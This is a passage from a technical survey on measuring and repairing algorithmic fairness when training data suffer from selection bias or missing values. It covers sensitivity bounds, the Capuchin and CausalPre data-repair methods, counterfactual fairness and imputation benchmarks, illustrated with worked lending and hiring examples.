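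Liu, Wang and Altman also tested the method on real selection, with patients from a single Boston hospital as the sample and All of Us as the target. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the estimates came close to the true increase in loss. A developer could adapt the method to fairness by comparing one group's upper bound with another group's lower bound, which uses a minimum in φ, but Liu, Wang and Altman did not test this.

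### When the sensitive attribute is in another data set

Sometimes the bank's sample includes the right people but doesn't record their ethnicity, perhaps because privacy law discourages collecting it. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) bound unfairness in this situation in *Beyond Internal Data*. For example, the bank knows applicants' savings and occupations, and a census gives occupation by ethnicity. No dataset contains all three variables, so they consider every joint distribution of the three that fits both sources.

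For example, a bank might have 100 applicants in one occupation, half of them from a minority, and approve only those with high savings. If 90 have high savings, the ten who don't could all be from the minority, which makes the approval rates 80% for the minority and 100% for the majority. If all ten are from the majority instead, the rates are reversed. The gap between the approval rates is therefore between −0.2 and 0.2. If only 50 applicants had high savings, the gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

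With three yes-or-no variables, a joint distribution has eight probabilities. The two sources fix all but two of them, so Ramineni and colleagues try 100 values for each and compute the gap for all 10,000 combinations. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range of computed gaps always contained the true value. But the range was wide, averaging 0.57 for the gap in approval rates, which can only lie between −1 and 1.

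They also suggest using the average of the range as an estimate. Across all the simulations, its errors had a mean of −0.002 but a standard deviation of 0.15, so the estimate for any one bank could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

Even a wide range can show whether a model meets a fairness threshold. In a version of the Adult dataset reduced to three variables, every possible ratio of women's to men's favourable predictions was below 0.8, the threshold under which US employment regulators may suspect discrimination.

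Trying every combination of values for the unknown probabilities soon becomes impossible, because five variables can leave 18 free probabilities, and 100 values for each would give 10³⁶ combinations. The demographic parity gap is a linear function of the unknown probabilities, so linear programming can find its extremes without this search. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) had already provided tools for computing the tightest possible bounds from two such sources.

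Ramineni and colleagues allow the mix of occupations to differ between the bank and the census, but they take the relationship between savings and occupation from the bank's data. If those data cover only approved applicants and approval depended on savings, that relationship is wrong for applicants as a whole, so the range may be wrong too.

### How strong an unrecorded cause would have to be

None of these bounds account for an unrecorded cause of selection, such as family help in the lending example. *Sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong such a cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

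*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) measures the strength of selection bias by the share of the population missing from the data. For each share, a program searches all the causal models that fit the graph and the observed values of A, Y and Ŷ, and reports the largest possible unfairness. The analyst does not need to know why people are missing.

Even a small share of missing people can greatly change a group's true positive rate. A file of 10,000 job applicants might include 2,000 from group b, of whom 200 are qualified. If the model approves 160 of those 200, the true positive rate is 80%. If 5% of the population is missing from the file, that is about 526 people. In the worst case, they are all qualified members of group b whom the model would reject, and the true positive rate falls to 160/726, or 22%. The group's overall approval rate would change less.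 If the model approves 600 of the 2,000, the same missing people would lower that rate from 30% to 24%.

Fawkes and colleagues found the same pattern across 14 public data sets, where demographic parity was the most robust of the common fairness measures. They judged that 85% of these data sets suffer from selection bias. On the Adult data set, they studied a model trained to satisfy equalized odds. When they allowed for up to 5% of people being missing and up to 5% of recorded outcomes being wrong, the upper bound on the model's unfairness reached the highest possible value.

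This worst case is usually implausible. A bank that keeps refused applications knows those applicants' groups and can calculate the model's predictions for them, which rules out many extreme possibilities. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and then adding more, so that the analyst can see which ones a reassuring result depends on.

Rambachan and colleagues limit the effect of the hidden cause in a way that is easier to discuss with a lender. They assume that, among people with the same recorded features, the default rate of those without loans is between Γ₁ and Γ₂ times the rate of those with loans. Setting both numbers to 1 assumes there is no hidden cause.

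In the family-help example, officers approved half the applicants, and 18% of those defaulted. With Γ₁ = 1 and Γ₂ = 2, the default rate among refused applicants is between 18% and 36%, so the rate for all applicants is between 18% and 27%. The true rate of 30% is outside this range because refused applicants would default 2.3 times as often as approved ones. Raising Γ₂ to 3 raises the upper bound for all applicants to 36%, so the range then includes the true rate.

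The choice of Γ can change who gets a loan as well as how fair a model looks. In their Australian data, Rambachan and colleagues compared an ordinary credit score with a cautious one that used the upper limit for Γ₂ = 2. If the bank had funded only the safest third of applications, switching scores would have reversed the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

Whether the score performs worse for poorer applicants also depends on the measure. Its squared error was larger for them than for richer applicants, and this gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default. But even assuming no hidden cause, the score ranked applicants about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.616 for poorer applicants and 0.603 for richer ones.

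The analyst must judge whether 1.69 is plausible, but data can help. A bank may know whether refused applicants defaulted on another product, such as a credit card. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) also proposes comparing the hidden cause with recorded ones. The analyst measures how much a recorded variable, such as income, improves predictions of the outcome and of selection, then judges whether an unrecorded variable could plausibly improve them more. The conclusion is fairly safe if only a variable far more influential than income could overturn it. The comparison is less reassuring where officers interviewed applicants to learn things the form left out.

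Some conclusions hold whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez also study selective labels without restricting how selection worked. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by demographic parity, and give a test of whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current model on the fairness-accuracy frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative model that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair for every possible set.

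For example, suppose that in each group a lender's model approves one type of applicant and refuses an equally large second type. Past loans show that at least 80% of all applicants of the first type default and at least 80% of the second type repay. Approving the second type instead of the first would leave each group's approval rate unchanged and reduce errors, regardless of whether the remaining applicants would have repaid.

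## When corrected data make a model fairer, and when they do not

The methods described so far make the bank's data more representative of its real applicants. Whether this also makes the model fairer depends on the source of the unfairness. If an accurate model of the whole population would treat the groups equally, selection may be the only problem, in which case correcting it is enough. But if people's outcomes already reflect discrimination, a model trained on even perfectly corrected data will reproduce it.

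### When selection alone makes a model unfair

Zhu and colleagues start with a population in which the most accurate model would be fair. By "fair" they mean that people with the same admissible features K get favourable predictions equally often in both groups. This is the case if no feature outside K both helps to predict Y and is related to A among people with the same K. They then prove that selection makes a model trained on such a population unfair if and only if two conditions hold:

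1. The outcome Y directly affects selection S.
2. The sensitive attribute A also directly affects S, or a feature outside K does and is related to A among people with the same K.

S is then a collider between Y and the other cause. The two become correlated in the training data, so the model starts using the other cause to predict Y.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 past borrowers in each of two groups, half in steady work and half in casual work. In both groups, steady workers repay 80% of the time and casual workers 40%. A model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from their job type and group, and the bank approves anyone whose estimate is above 50%. The bank then loses some of its records.

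| Records lost | Casual workers' repayment rate in the file (a / b) | Share of all applicants approved (a / b) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% / 40% | 50% / 50% |
| A random half of group a's records | 40% / 40% | 50% / 50% |
| Half of the defaulters in both groups | 57% / 57% | 100% / 100% |
| Half of the defaulters in group a only | 57% / 40% | 100% / 50% |

In the third row, the model is fair but approves loans for casual workers who will mostly default. It favours one group only in the fourth row, where both conditions hold. Leaving group out of the features might not help. If the lost records all came from one branch that mainly serves group a, a model that uses branch as a feature could make the same mistake.

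The proof assumes that no two influences cancel exactly, but here they easily could. If the bank loses half of the defaulters in both groups, then separately loses a random half of group a's remaining records, selection depends on both Y and A, yet casual workers' repayment rate in the file is 57% in both groups. A distorted rate also matters only if it moves people across the cut-off. If casual workers repaid 20% of the time, losing half of group a's defaulters would raise the rate for casual workers in that group to 33%, and the model would still refuse them.

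Zhu and colleagues tested their result on 200,000 simulated people from a fair population. They trained a logistic regression on data selected in five different ways and used equal opportunity to measure its unfairness on complete test data.

| What selection depended on | F1 score | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.957 | 0.001 |
| Variables related to A, but not Y (two versions) | 0.957 | 0.015 and 0.017 |
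| Y alone | 0.957 | 0.002 |
| Y and a feature related to A | 0.850 | 0.235 |

The selection that made the model unfair also made it less accurate, because the model relied on a feature that doesn't help predict Y in the population. Fairness and accuracy don't conflict here. When Zhu and colleagues trained models on the simulated data, using their bound on unfairness as a penalty, the F1 score rose by more than 10% in some cases.

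### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem describes the most accurate possible classifier, trained on unlimited data. With real samples and simpler models, selection can cause unfairness even if it doesn't depend on Y. For example, a linear model best fits the most common kinds of people in the training data, and the rarer kinds may belong mostly to one group.

Every kind of person must also have some chance of being selected. Otherwise even unlimited data may not show which of two rules is right, as with the police file in the first section.

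The theorem also assumes that every cause of selection other than Y is a recorded feature. If loan officers are stricter with one group, a hidden cause such as family help can do the same damage as selection on the outcome, even though no arrow runs from Y to S.

Many methods for correcting selection assume covariate shift, meaning that Y is independent of S given the features. This assumption rules out the first condition, so if the population is otherwise fair, these methods cannot correct the one kind of selection that would make an ideal classifier unfair.

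The fourth row of the lending table shows why. The file contains 350 of group a's 500 casual workers, so weighting by job and group counts each of them 1.43 times. This scales up the 200 who repaid and the 150 who defaulted equally, so the repayment rate stays at 57%. The bank needs information about the outcome. If a credit bureau reports that 400 of group a's borrowers defaulted, but the file has only 200 of them, the bank can count each defaulter in the file twice. The casual workers' repayment rate then returns to 40%.

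### When outcomes already reflect discrimination

Now suppose employers pay group b less, so fewer of its members have high incomes. High earners in both groups repay 90% of the time and low earners 40%. The bank used to approve every high earner and a random 10% of low earners. Its new model approves only high earners.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High earners | 700 | 400 |
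| High earners in the file | 700 | 400 |
| Low earners in the file | 30 | 60 |
| Approval rate, people in the file | 96% | 87% |
| Approval rate, all applicants | 70% | 40% |
| True positive rate, people in the file | 98% | 94% |
| True positive rate, all applicants | 84% | 60% |

If the bank corrects the file perfectly, by counting each low earner ten times, the measured gap in approval rates grows from 9 percentage points to 30, and the gap in true positive rates from 4 points to 24. The model has not changed, since it approves high earners either way. The past policy had removed most low earners from the file, which hid most of the income difference between the groups. A developer who judged the correction by whether the measured gap shrank would wrongly reject it.

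Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that, even with representative data and the best possible model, error rates usually differ between groups whose features or outcomes differ.

To find out what explains a gap, they reweight the whole population so that some variable V has the same distribution as in one group. They weight each person in proportion to P(A = a | V), then compare the result for the weighted population with the result for that group. In the example, the weights for group b are 400/1,100 for high earners and 600/900 for low earners. The weighted population has a true positive rate of 60%, the same as group b's, so the difference in incomes explains the whole gap.

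This comparison doesn't show that the gap is acceptable, because the incomes reflect discrimination by employers. It also can't show that the model is good, since a model that approved only low earners would pass the same test.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, argue that a fair system in a biased world needs a new "ground truth", because it cannot rely only on data that past discrimination has shaped. The developer has to describe how the data would look in a fairer world, and so must decide which influences of the protected attribute A to remove. US and EU law offer some guidance. *Disparate treatment* doctrine forbids using A in the decision. *Disparate impact* doctrine also covers neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group, but may allow a practice that the business needs.

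### Adding and deleting rows: Capuchin

*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) changes the training data to remove disallowed influences of A. The user sorts the features into admissible ones, K, and inadmissible ones. The method aims for *justifiable fairness*, which requires the interventional fairness described earlier to hold for K and every larger set of features containing it. A model is justifiably fair if every chain of arrows from A to the prediction passes through an admissible feature.

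The user doesn't have to draw the causal graph. Salimi and colleagues prove that a model is justifiably fair if it closely reproduces the training data's probabilities and, in those data, Y is independent of A and the inadmissible features given K. Their system, Capuchin, therefore adds and deletes rows until this independence holds, trying to change as few as possible.

Suppose that 100 equally qualified people applied for a job, and qualifications are the only admissible feature.

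| | Men hired | Men rejected | Women hired | Women rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| After repair | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |

The employer hired 60% of these applicants overall, so the hiring rate in the repaired data is 60% for each sex. Salimi and colleagues call this version of the repair *independent coupling*. It keeps 60 men and 40 women but changes 56 rows. Deleting the rows for 28 of the 30 rejected women would also equalise the hiring rates, at 83%, with half as many changes. But only 12 women would remain, so a repair that changes few rows can still badly distort the proportions of men and women in the data.

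Finding the smallest repair is very hard for large tables. One version of Capuchin uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies every strict rule and as many optional rules as possible. The strict rules enforce the independence, and each optional rule keeps one original row. Another version approximates the table of counts with matrix factorisation. Both versions can repair each combination of admissible values separately.

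Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on the Adult data, where the income column gives household income for married people, most of whom are men. They treated marital status as inadmissible, and education, occupation, age and working hours as admissible. They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a favourable prediction between groups among people with the same admissible features. A partial repair with MaxSAT removed almost 50% of this discrimination and reduced accuracy by only 1%.

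Dropping A and the inadmissible features from training is simpler. It reduced discrimination about as much as Capuchin did but lowered accuracy more. Salimi and colleagues attribute Capuchin's higher accuracy to enforcing the independence only approximately, so some disallowed information may remain in the repaired data.

On COMPAS, all versions reduced discrimination, and some models became more accurate. Two earlier methods that aim for demographic parity sometimes increased the disparity between people with the same criminal record and charges.

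The proofs assume that the training data represent the population, and Salimi and colleagues leave unrepresentative data to future work. Even if the file had selection bias, an exact repair would still make the model ignore A and the inadmissible features. But the model could learn the wrong outcome rates for each combination of admissible features. With a partial repair, the remaining discrimination measured in the file could also differ from that in the population. The bank should therefore correct the selection bias before using Capuchin.

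### Redrawing the outcomes: CausalPre

Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, object that methods like Capuchin can distort relationships that have nothing to do with discrimination. In their example of hiring for manual work, such a repair could leave data in which every man is strong and every woman is weak. CausalPre instead aims to keep the relationships among the features and change only how Y depends on them. Its target distribution is

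P(all features, including A) × P(Y | features allowed to affect the decision).

The allowed features are the admissible ones and any others the user considers unrelated to the sensitive information. In the hiring example, CausalPre would keep the same mix of men and women and mark each person as hired with 60% probability.

With many columns, the joint distribution is too large to estimate directly, so CausalPre works in four steps:

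1. Measure how strongly each pair of columns is related.
2. Put strongly related columns into small groups that overlap.
3. Make a further group from Y and the allowed features most closely related to it.
4. Draw a new table one group at a time, using the columns already drawn to predict the next ones.

On Census-KDD, a data set with about 196,000 people and 28 columns, CausalPre reduced discrimination by 77% for logistic regression, 69% for random forests and 59% for neural networks, while the AUC fell by less than 0.7%. The repair took under two minutes, whereas Capuchin's MaxSAT version did not finish within eight hours. On Adult, CausalPre distorted the data less than half as much as Capuchin's matrix version, and its AUC was 1.67% higher on average.

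CausalPre draws new outcomes from the observed rates, so it also assumes that those rates are right. If the repayment rate for casual workers is too high in the bank's file, it will also be too high in the new table.

### The choice of admissible features

Neither method can determine which features should be admissible. In the example of unequal pay, the choice makes a large difference to who gets a loan:

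| | Income admissible | Income inadmissible |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of repaying, high earners | 90% | 67.5% |
| Predicted chance of repaying, low earners | 40% | 67.5% |
| Approved in group a | 70% | 100% |
| Approved in group b | 40% | 100% |
| Loans that default | 110 | 650 |

The model is justifiably fair whether or not income is admissible. If income is admissible, Capuchin has nothing to repair, because people with the same income already repay equally often in both groups. If it is inadmissible, no useful feature remains, so the model predicts the average chance of repaying for everyone and approves them all.

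People can reasonably disagree about this choice, and both methods require the user to classify each feature as either entirely acceptable or entirely unacceptable. In their test on Adult, Salimi and colleagues allowed occupation and education to affect predictions even though gender influences both. On COMPAS, they allowed the number of prior convictions, which partly reflects how heavily the police patrol different neighbourhoods. Someone who objects to those influences would not regard the repaired data as fair, however well the repair worked.

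### Causal definitions of fairness in a selected sample

Some fairness definitions refer to what A causes. Plečko and Bareinboim separate the direct effect of A on a decision from its effects through other variables. For example, in 1973, men who applied to graduate school at Berkeley were more likely than women to get in, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. A direct effect of gender on admission would be discriminatory, but an effect through the choice of department might be acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that such mechanisms cannot be distinguished using statistical measures alone, even with unlimited data.

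Selection can add a correlation that looks like a direct effect. Suppose the earlier family-help figures hold in both groups, so that half the applicants have help and repay 90% of the time, while the other half repay 50% of the time. If the bank approves everyone in group a but only people with help in group b, the repayment rates in the file are 70% for group a and 90% for group b. Group membership then seems to have a direct effect of 20 percentage points on repayment, although it has none.

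*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes the same point about police records of drug use. Race might affect drug use, or race and some hidden factor might both affect whom the police record, and the selected data can look the same either way. If both are happening, removing the whole correlation between race and drug use does not show how much of it each caused.

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies to individuals. A prediction is fair if the person would have received the same one had their sensitive attribute been different:

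P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received with A = a′. To calculate it, developers fit a causal model of how A affects the features. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) show that nearly all such models assume *ignorability*, which means that if A had been different for one group, that group's features would on average look like those of the other group.

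Assuming ignorability is reasonable in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the treatment. For law school applicants, it means assuming that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have looked just like the women who applied. But some of those men might never have gone to college or applied, and in the 1950s most of them probably wouldn't have.

Even if ignorability holds in the general population, as it roughly might for sex at birth, selection can break it. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic prove that such a model can give the right counterfactuals in a selected sample only if

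P(S(a) = 1 | x, a) / P(S = 1 | a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | x, a) / P(S = 1 | a′).

In words, changing A would have to multiply everyone's chance of being in the data by the same factor.

They use disability to illustrate what goes wrong. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people with a certain disability are outstanding students, and that the rate is the same among people without it. The disability makes it much harder to apply to law school.

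| | Without the disability | With the disability |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding students who apply | 200 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Other students who apply | 400 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Outstanding students among applicants | 33% | 75% |

Without the disability, an outstanding student would be 1.7 times as likely to apply and any other student 10 times as likely, so the condition fails. The fitted model assumes that disabled applicants would, without their disability, resemble the average applicant without one. But 75% of disabled applicants are outstanding, compared with 33% of applicants without a disability. A predictor that is "counterfactually fair" according to this model would therefore underrate disabled applicants.

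This problem is hard to avoid because the protected attribute almost always influences who is in a data set, as Fawkes and colleagues observe in *The Fragility of Fairness*. Even the standard version of the Berkeley data covers only the six largest of 85 departments, as *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) notes. That paper's statistical test could not rule out that admissions were fair. Allowing for selection would not change that conclusion, because it only adds to the causal models that could have produced the data. But the added models also make it easier for an unfair process to pass the test.

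### Which properties of an accurate model survive selection

Pfohl and colleagues work out what happens when a developer trains the most accurate possible model on selected data and uses it on the whole population. They consider three properties:

- *Calibration* within each group: of the people in a group whose score is 70%, 70% have Y = 1.
- *Sufficiency*: people with the same score have Y = 1 equally often in every group, even if the score itself is too high or too low.
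- *Separation*: among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group. This guarantees equalized odds at any cut-off.

The table shows which properties are guaranteed for a model that uses both X and A.

| Selection depends on | Calibration | Sufficiency | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, A or both | Yes | Yes | No |
| Y only | No | Yes | No |
| Y together with X, A or both | No | No | No |

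The example of lost records illustrates the rows. If the bank loses half of the defaulters in both groups, casual workers score 57% although only 40% of them repay. Calibration fails, but sufficiency holds because a score of 57% corresponds to a 40% repayment rate in both groups. If the bank loses half of the defaulters in group a only, steady workers still repay 80% of the time in both groups but score 89% in group a and 80% in group b, so scores no longer mean the same in both groups.

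Pfohl and colleagues simulated three of these cases, in which selection depended on X, on Y, or on Y and A together. They trained models on 50,000 selected people and tested them on 20,000 people from the full population. The calibration results matched the theory in all three cases.

An accurate model usually fails to satisfy separation even with complete data, so selection is not the cause. The exception is a model that uses only X in a population where Y causes X in the same way in every group, as when a disease causes the same symptoms in men and women. Pfohl and colleagues also require that selection not depend on A, but this condition seems unnecessary. If people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in every group, any score calculated from those features alone also has the same distribution for them in every group, whatever data the developer trained on.

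## Testing the repaired data and model

The worked examples so far stated the true figures, so we could check whether each correction worked. A real bank doesn't know the true figures, but it can still test a method on complete data by removing values or people in the way its causal graph describes, applying the method, and comparing the result with the original data.

### A test with deliberate damage

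The test has six steps:

1. Find complete data. These might come from a year when the bank required payslips from everyone. Set part of them aside for testing.
2. Damage the rest as the graph describes. If women leave the income box blank 40% of the time and men 10%, delete incomes at those rates. If approval depended on job and reported income, delete whole rows with matching probabilities.
3. Repair the damage with each candidate method, using only the training rows.
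4. Train the same type of model on the undamaged data and on each repaired version.
5. Compare the models' accuracy, group error rates and stability on the test rows. If future applicants will leave blanks, the test rows need similar blanks.
6. Repeat with new random splits and deletions, because a single run can mislead.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Arif Khan and colleagues found that some existing implementations of imputation methods leaked information from the test data into training, and they had to fix this before they could compare the methods.

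The standard for a repair is the model trained on undamaged data, not a gap of zero between groups. Suppose a bank gets these results:

| | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | Gap | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged data | 74% | 66% | 8 points | 0.92 |
| Repair 1 | 73% | 65% | 8 points | 0.91 |
| Repair 2 | 61% | 58% | 3 points | 0.80 |

Repair 2 has the smallest gap, but only because its model refuses more creditworthy people of both sexes. Repair 1 corrected the data as intended. If the bank finds an 8-point gap unacceptable, it can add a fairness constraint after the repair.

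Stability here means that a person would get the same decision if the training data had been slightly different. Arif Khan and colleagues measure it by training 50 models, each on a random 80% of the training rows. For each person, they calculate

|B₊ − B₋| / 50,

where B₊ and B₋ are the numbers of models that predict the favourable and unfavourable outcomes. If 45 of the 50 models would approve an applicant, the stability is 0.8. If 25 would, it is zero, and the decision is effectively a coin toss. The average over all test rows is the model's stability.

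Complete data often come from an unusual period or branch, so the bank also needs a small representative sample of its current applicants. It can build one by following up people who left blanks and by approving some applicants at random, as described earlier. A sample this small can reveal only serious failures. With 200 creditworthy people in each group and true positive rates of about 70%, the standard error of the gap is 4.6 percentage points, so a fair model could appear to have a gap of eight or nine points by chance. Measuring the gap to within three points would take about 1,800 creditworthy people per group. The damage test is usually more useful for choosing between two similar repairs, because the bank can run it on more people and repeat it.

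### Repeating the test under rival graphs

The graph determines how the test damages the data, so a wrong graph makes the test misleading. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, imputing incomes within job type worked when job type affected who answered, but not when income did. A bank that simulated only the first case would conclude that its method works, even if income affected who answered in its real data.

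Running the test under every graph that the bank's staff consider plausible is safer than relying on one. Three disputed arrows produce up to eight graphs. If an arrow runs from income to its own missingness indicator, the bank can't tell from the file how strong the effect is, so it has to try several strengths. Low earners might be two, three or five times as likely as high earners to leave the box blank, for example. A repair that does tolerably under all of these is a better choice than one that does best under the staff's preferred graph and badly under another. If the choice depends on a single arrow, the bank knows to investigate that arrow next.

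In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used rival causal graphs to check common advice about selecting features, tuning models and adjusting their decisions after training. On the Adult data, a causal discovery algorithm left two links without a direction, one between gender and occupation. They fitted a statistical model to each version of the graph, generated new data from it and trained classifiers on those data. With an arrow from gender to occupation, dropping working hours and marital status widened the gap in true positive rates by 0.15, while dropping education, relationship and age narrowed it by up to 0.13. With the arrow reversed, dropping features narrowed the gap every time. Across six prediction tasks, two popular methods of adjusting decisions gave inconsistent results in most cases.

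Part of this disagreement may be an artefact of how well the linear models fitted each graph, because two graphs that imply the same independences can in principle generate the same data. A bank would also rule out the arrow from occupation to gender from the start, since it is hard to see how a person's occupation could cause their gender. Rival missingness graphs don't have the first problem, because the analyst deletes different values under each one.

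### Fifteen methods on seven data sets

Shades-of-Null, a test suite that Arif Khan and colleagues published in 2025, applies this kind of test in 29,736 *pipelines*, or complete runs from damaged data to a tested model. The pipelines cover 15 ways of handling missing values, six types of model and seven data sets, which range from about 900 people in a diabetes study to 302,640 in US employment data.

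The researchers started with complete data and designed the blanks to resemble what people might really withhold. In the diabetes data, for example, they deleted answers about family history, exercise, sleep and regular medicine:

- MCAR: every answer had the same chance of being blank.
- MAR: women were twice as likely as men to have a blank for family history, at 20% and 10%.
- MNAR: people with a family history of diabetes had a 25% chance of a blank there, and people without one had a 5% chance.

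A further scenario mixed the three mechanisms. About 30% of both the training and the test data had blanks.

No method was best throughout. Three machine-learning methods, missForest and two that use neural networks, usually led to the most accurate models. A fourth, NOMI, came close and was much faster. On the employment data, it took about six minutes to train, compared with 29 hours for the slowest method. Filling in medians and most common values took about a second and was often competitive. Two methods designed for MNAR data did no better on it than the others. Deleting incomplete rows hurt performance most on the small data sets. On the diabetes data under MNAR, it lowered the F1 score by up to 0.1.

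The models trained on imputed data were mostly about as fair as the model trained on clean data, with a similar gap in true positive rates whether that gap was large or almost zero. The main exception was BoostClean, which chooses repairs and trains the predictive model together. A minus sign in the table means the gap is in the opposite direction.

| Gap in true positive rates | Clean data | BoostClean |
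|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.10 | about 0 |
| Bank marketing | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Law school | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Heart disease | 0.01 | −0.02 |

BoostClean's fairness on the income data came at a price, because its F1 score was about 0.08 lower than that of the other methods.

The type of model mattered more for fairness than the imputer did. Under mixed missingness, the correlation between fairness and using a particular imputer was between −0.1 and 0.1 for every imputer. The correlation between fairness and using a particular model type was at least 0.4 for one of the six types and −0.4 or lower for another.

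Imputation accuracy was also a poor predictor of the final model's performance. On the diabetes data, one simple method had an F1 score near 0 for the imputed categories and three advanced methods had scores near 1, yet all four led to accurate models. A flexible model can often make up for bad values in one column by using other columns.

How evenly a method imputed the two groups' values also didn't reliably predict how fair the final model was. On German credit with mixed missingness, some methods imputed one group's values much better and others favoured the other group, but five of these methods led to models with nearly the same gap, about 0.02. On the diabetes data under MAR, four methods imputed both groups' values about equally well, but the gaps in the final models ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. A bank that has shown its imputed incomes are right on average for both sexes therefore still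 has to test the lending model for fairness.

### When the blanks change after training

All these results are for data where values go missing in the same way in training and in use. How values go missing often changes, for example when a bank redesigns its form or starts importing incomes from payroll records.

In the MNAR version of the income example, where mostly low earners leave the box blank, a model that treats "blank" as a separate answer learns that casual workers with blank incomes repay 61% of the time and steady workers with blank incomes 71%. Suppose a new form explains why the bank asks about income, and people then leave the box blank only by accident. The repayment rates for applicants with blank incomes will rise to 66% for casual workers and 84% for steady workers. If the bank requires a 75% chance of repayment and keeps using the old model, it will refuse steady workers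 with blank incomes, even though on average they now meet that requirement. Most of the harm would fall on whichever group leaves more blanks.

Arif Khan and colleagues tested such changes by varying the mechanism or share of missing values between training and testing. In the diabetes results, most imputation methods lost only about 5% in F1 even with half the training data incomplete, compared with 10% for deletion. Missing values in the test data did more harm than those in the training data.

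Fairness was much less predictable. With missForest and MCAR training data, the model was as fair as one trained on clean data when 30% of values were missing in both training and testing, but less fair when 10% or 50% of the training values were missing. With MAR training data, the pattern was reversed. The test set had only about 300 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter*, studied the same problem on 36 data sets. When the mechanism changed between training and testing, models that relied on standard imputers kept only 70–72% of the accuracy they would have had with complete data. The researchers' own method kept 84%. It starts with the standard imputation that works best on validation data, then adds a correction δ to each imputed value. In its simplest form, it trains the corrections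 and the classifier together to minimise

prediction loss + λ‖δ‖²,

where the second term keeps the corrections small. A neural network learns to predict the corrections, so that the method also works for new people.

The next table compares this method with whichever standard imputer turned out best on the test data.

| Training → use | Average difference in accuracy | Cases where the new method won |
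|---|---|---|
| 10% missing → 30% | −1.5 points | 25% |
| 10% missing → 50% | +12.4 points | 74% |
| 30% missing → 10% | −1.5 points | 26% |
| 30% missing → 50% | +14.3 points | 82% |
| MCAR → MAR | −1.3 points | 24% |
| MCAR → MNAR | +17.8 points | 80% |
| MNAR → MAR | −2.7 points | 23% |
| MNAR → MCAR | +13.5 points | 80% |

The method helped a lot when half or more of the values were missing at the time the model was used, or when a change in the missingness mechanism involved MNAR data and the test data were not MAR. It was slightly worse in milder cases. When nothing changed between training and use, it was about as good as filling in column averages. As in Shades-of-Null, imputation error was only weakly related to accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.32.

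Salvador and colleagues did not measure group fairness, and they warn that imputing missing values to improve accuracy could amplify biases in the data. Corrections that raise overall accuracy may mostly benefit the largest group. A bank that expects its pattern of missing values to change should therefore include that change in its damage test and check each group's error rates separately.

### Deleting incomplete rows

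In *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026) found that deleting incomplete rows led to the fairest models on average. They also concluded that the missingness mechanism had little effect on fairness. However, statisticians usually advise against deletion, and the accuracy results in Shades-of-Null support that advice.

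The researchers removed values from the German credit, Adult and COMPAS data sets until 50% of the data were incomplete. They then either deleted the incomplete rows or filled the blanks with the most common value, a regression prediction or an average of similar people's values. They trained four types of classifier on the resulting data and tested them on data with no values removed. They repeated this 20 to 100 times for each data set and used analysis of variance to test whether average results differed between conditions by more than chance would explain.

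With two sensitive attributes per data set and three fairness measures, there were 18 tests each for the choice of classifier and the method of handling missing values. The classifier had a significant effect on fairness in 16 tests and the method of handling missing values in 13. Random forests were the fairest on average and logistic regression the least fair. Filling in missing values with the most common value or an average of similar people's values led to the least fair models.

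The mechanism had a significant effect in four of the 18 tests, where chance alone would produce about one. The two strongest results were both for sex on the Adult data, for demographic parity and false positive rates (p ≤ 0.0001). In both, its effect also depended on how the researchers handled the missing values. So "little effect" is a fair summary for most of the tests, but not for sex on the Adult data.

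The design favoured deletion in several ways. In the MAR data, blanks depended only on the sensitive attribute, and in the MNAR data they depended on the hidden value. As long as the blanks did not also depend on the outcome, complete rows still showed the right outcome rates for people with given features, as with the applicants who hid low incomes in an earlier example. Deletion then mainly reduces the sample size, and on Adult it would still have left about 15,000 training rows. Filling much of a column with the same value weakens the relationship between that feature and the outcome, and so does leaving the outcome out of the imputation model, as Bhatti and colleagues did. They also tested the models on people with no blanks, whereas a real lender would have to score applicants who leave blanks and couldn't delete them.

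Arif Khan and colleagues list deletion as the least effective strategy for accuracy, fairness and stability. Their evidence on fairness is weaker than this suggests, because deletion made the model fairer on the bank marketing data under MAR and MNAR. They attribute this to their design, in which disadvantaged people withheld facts that would have counted against them, so deletion removed those people from the training data.

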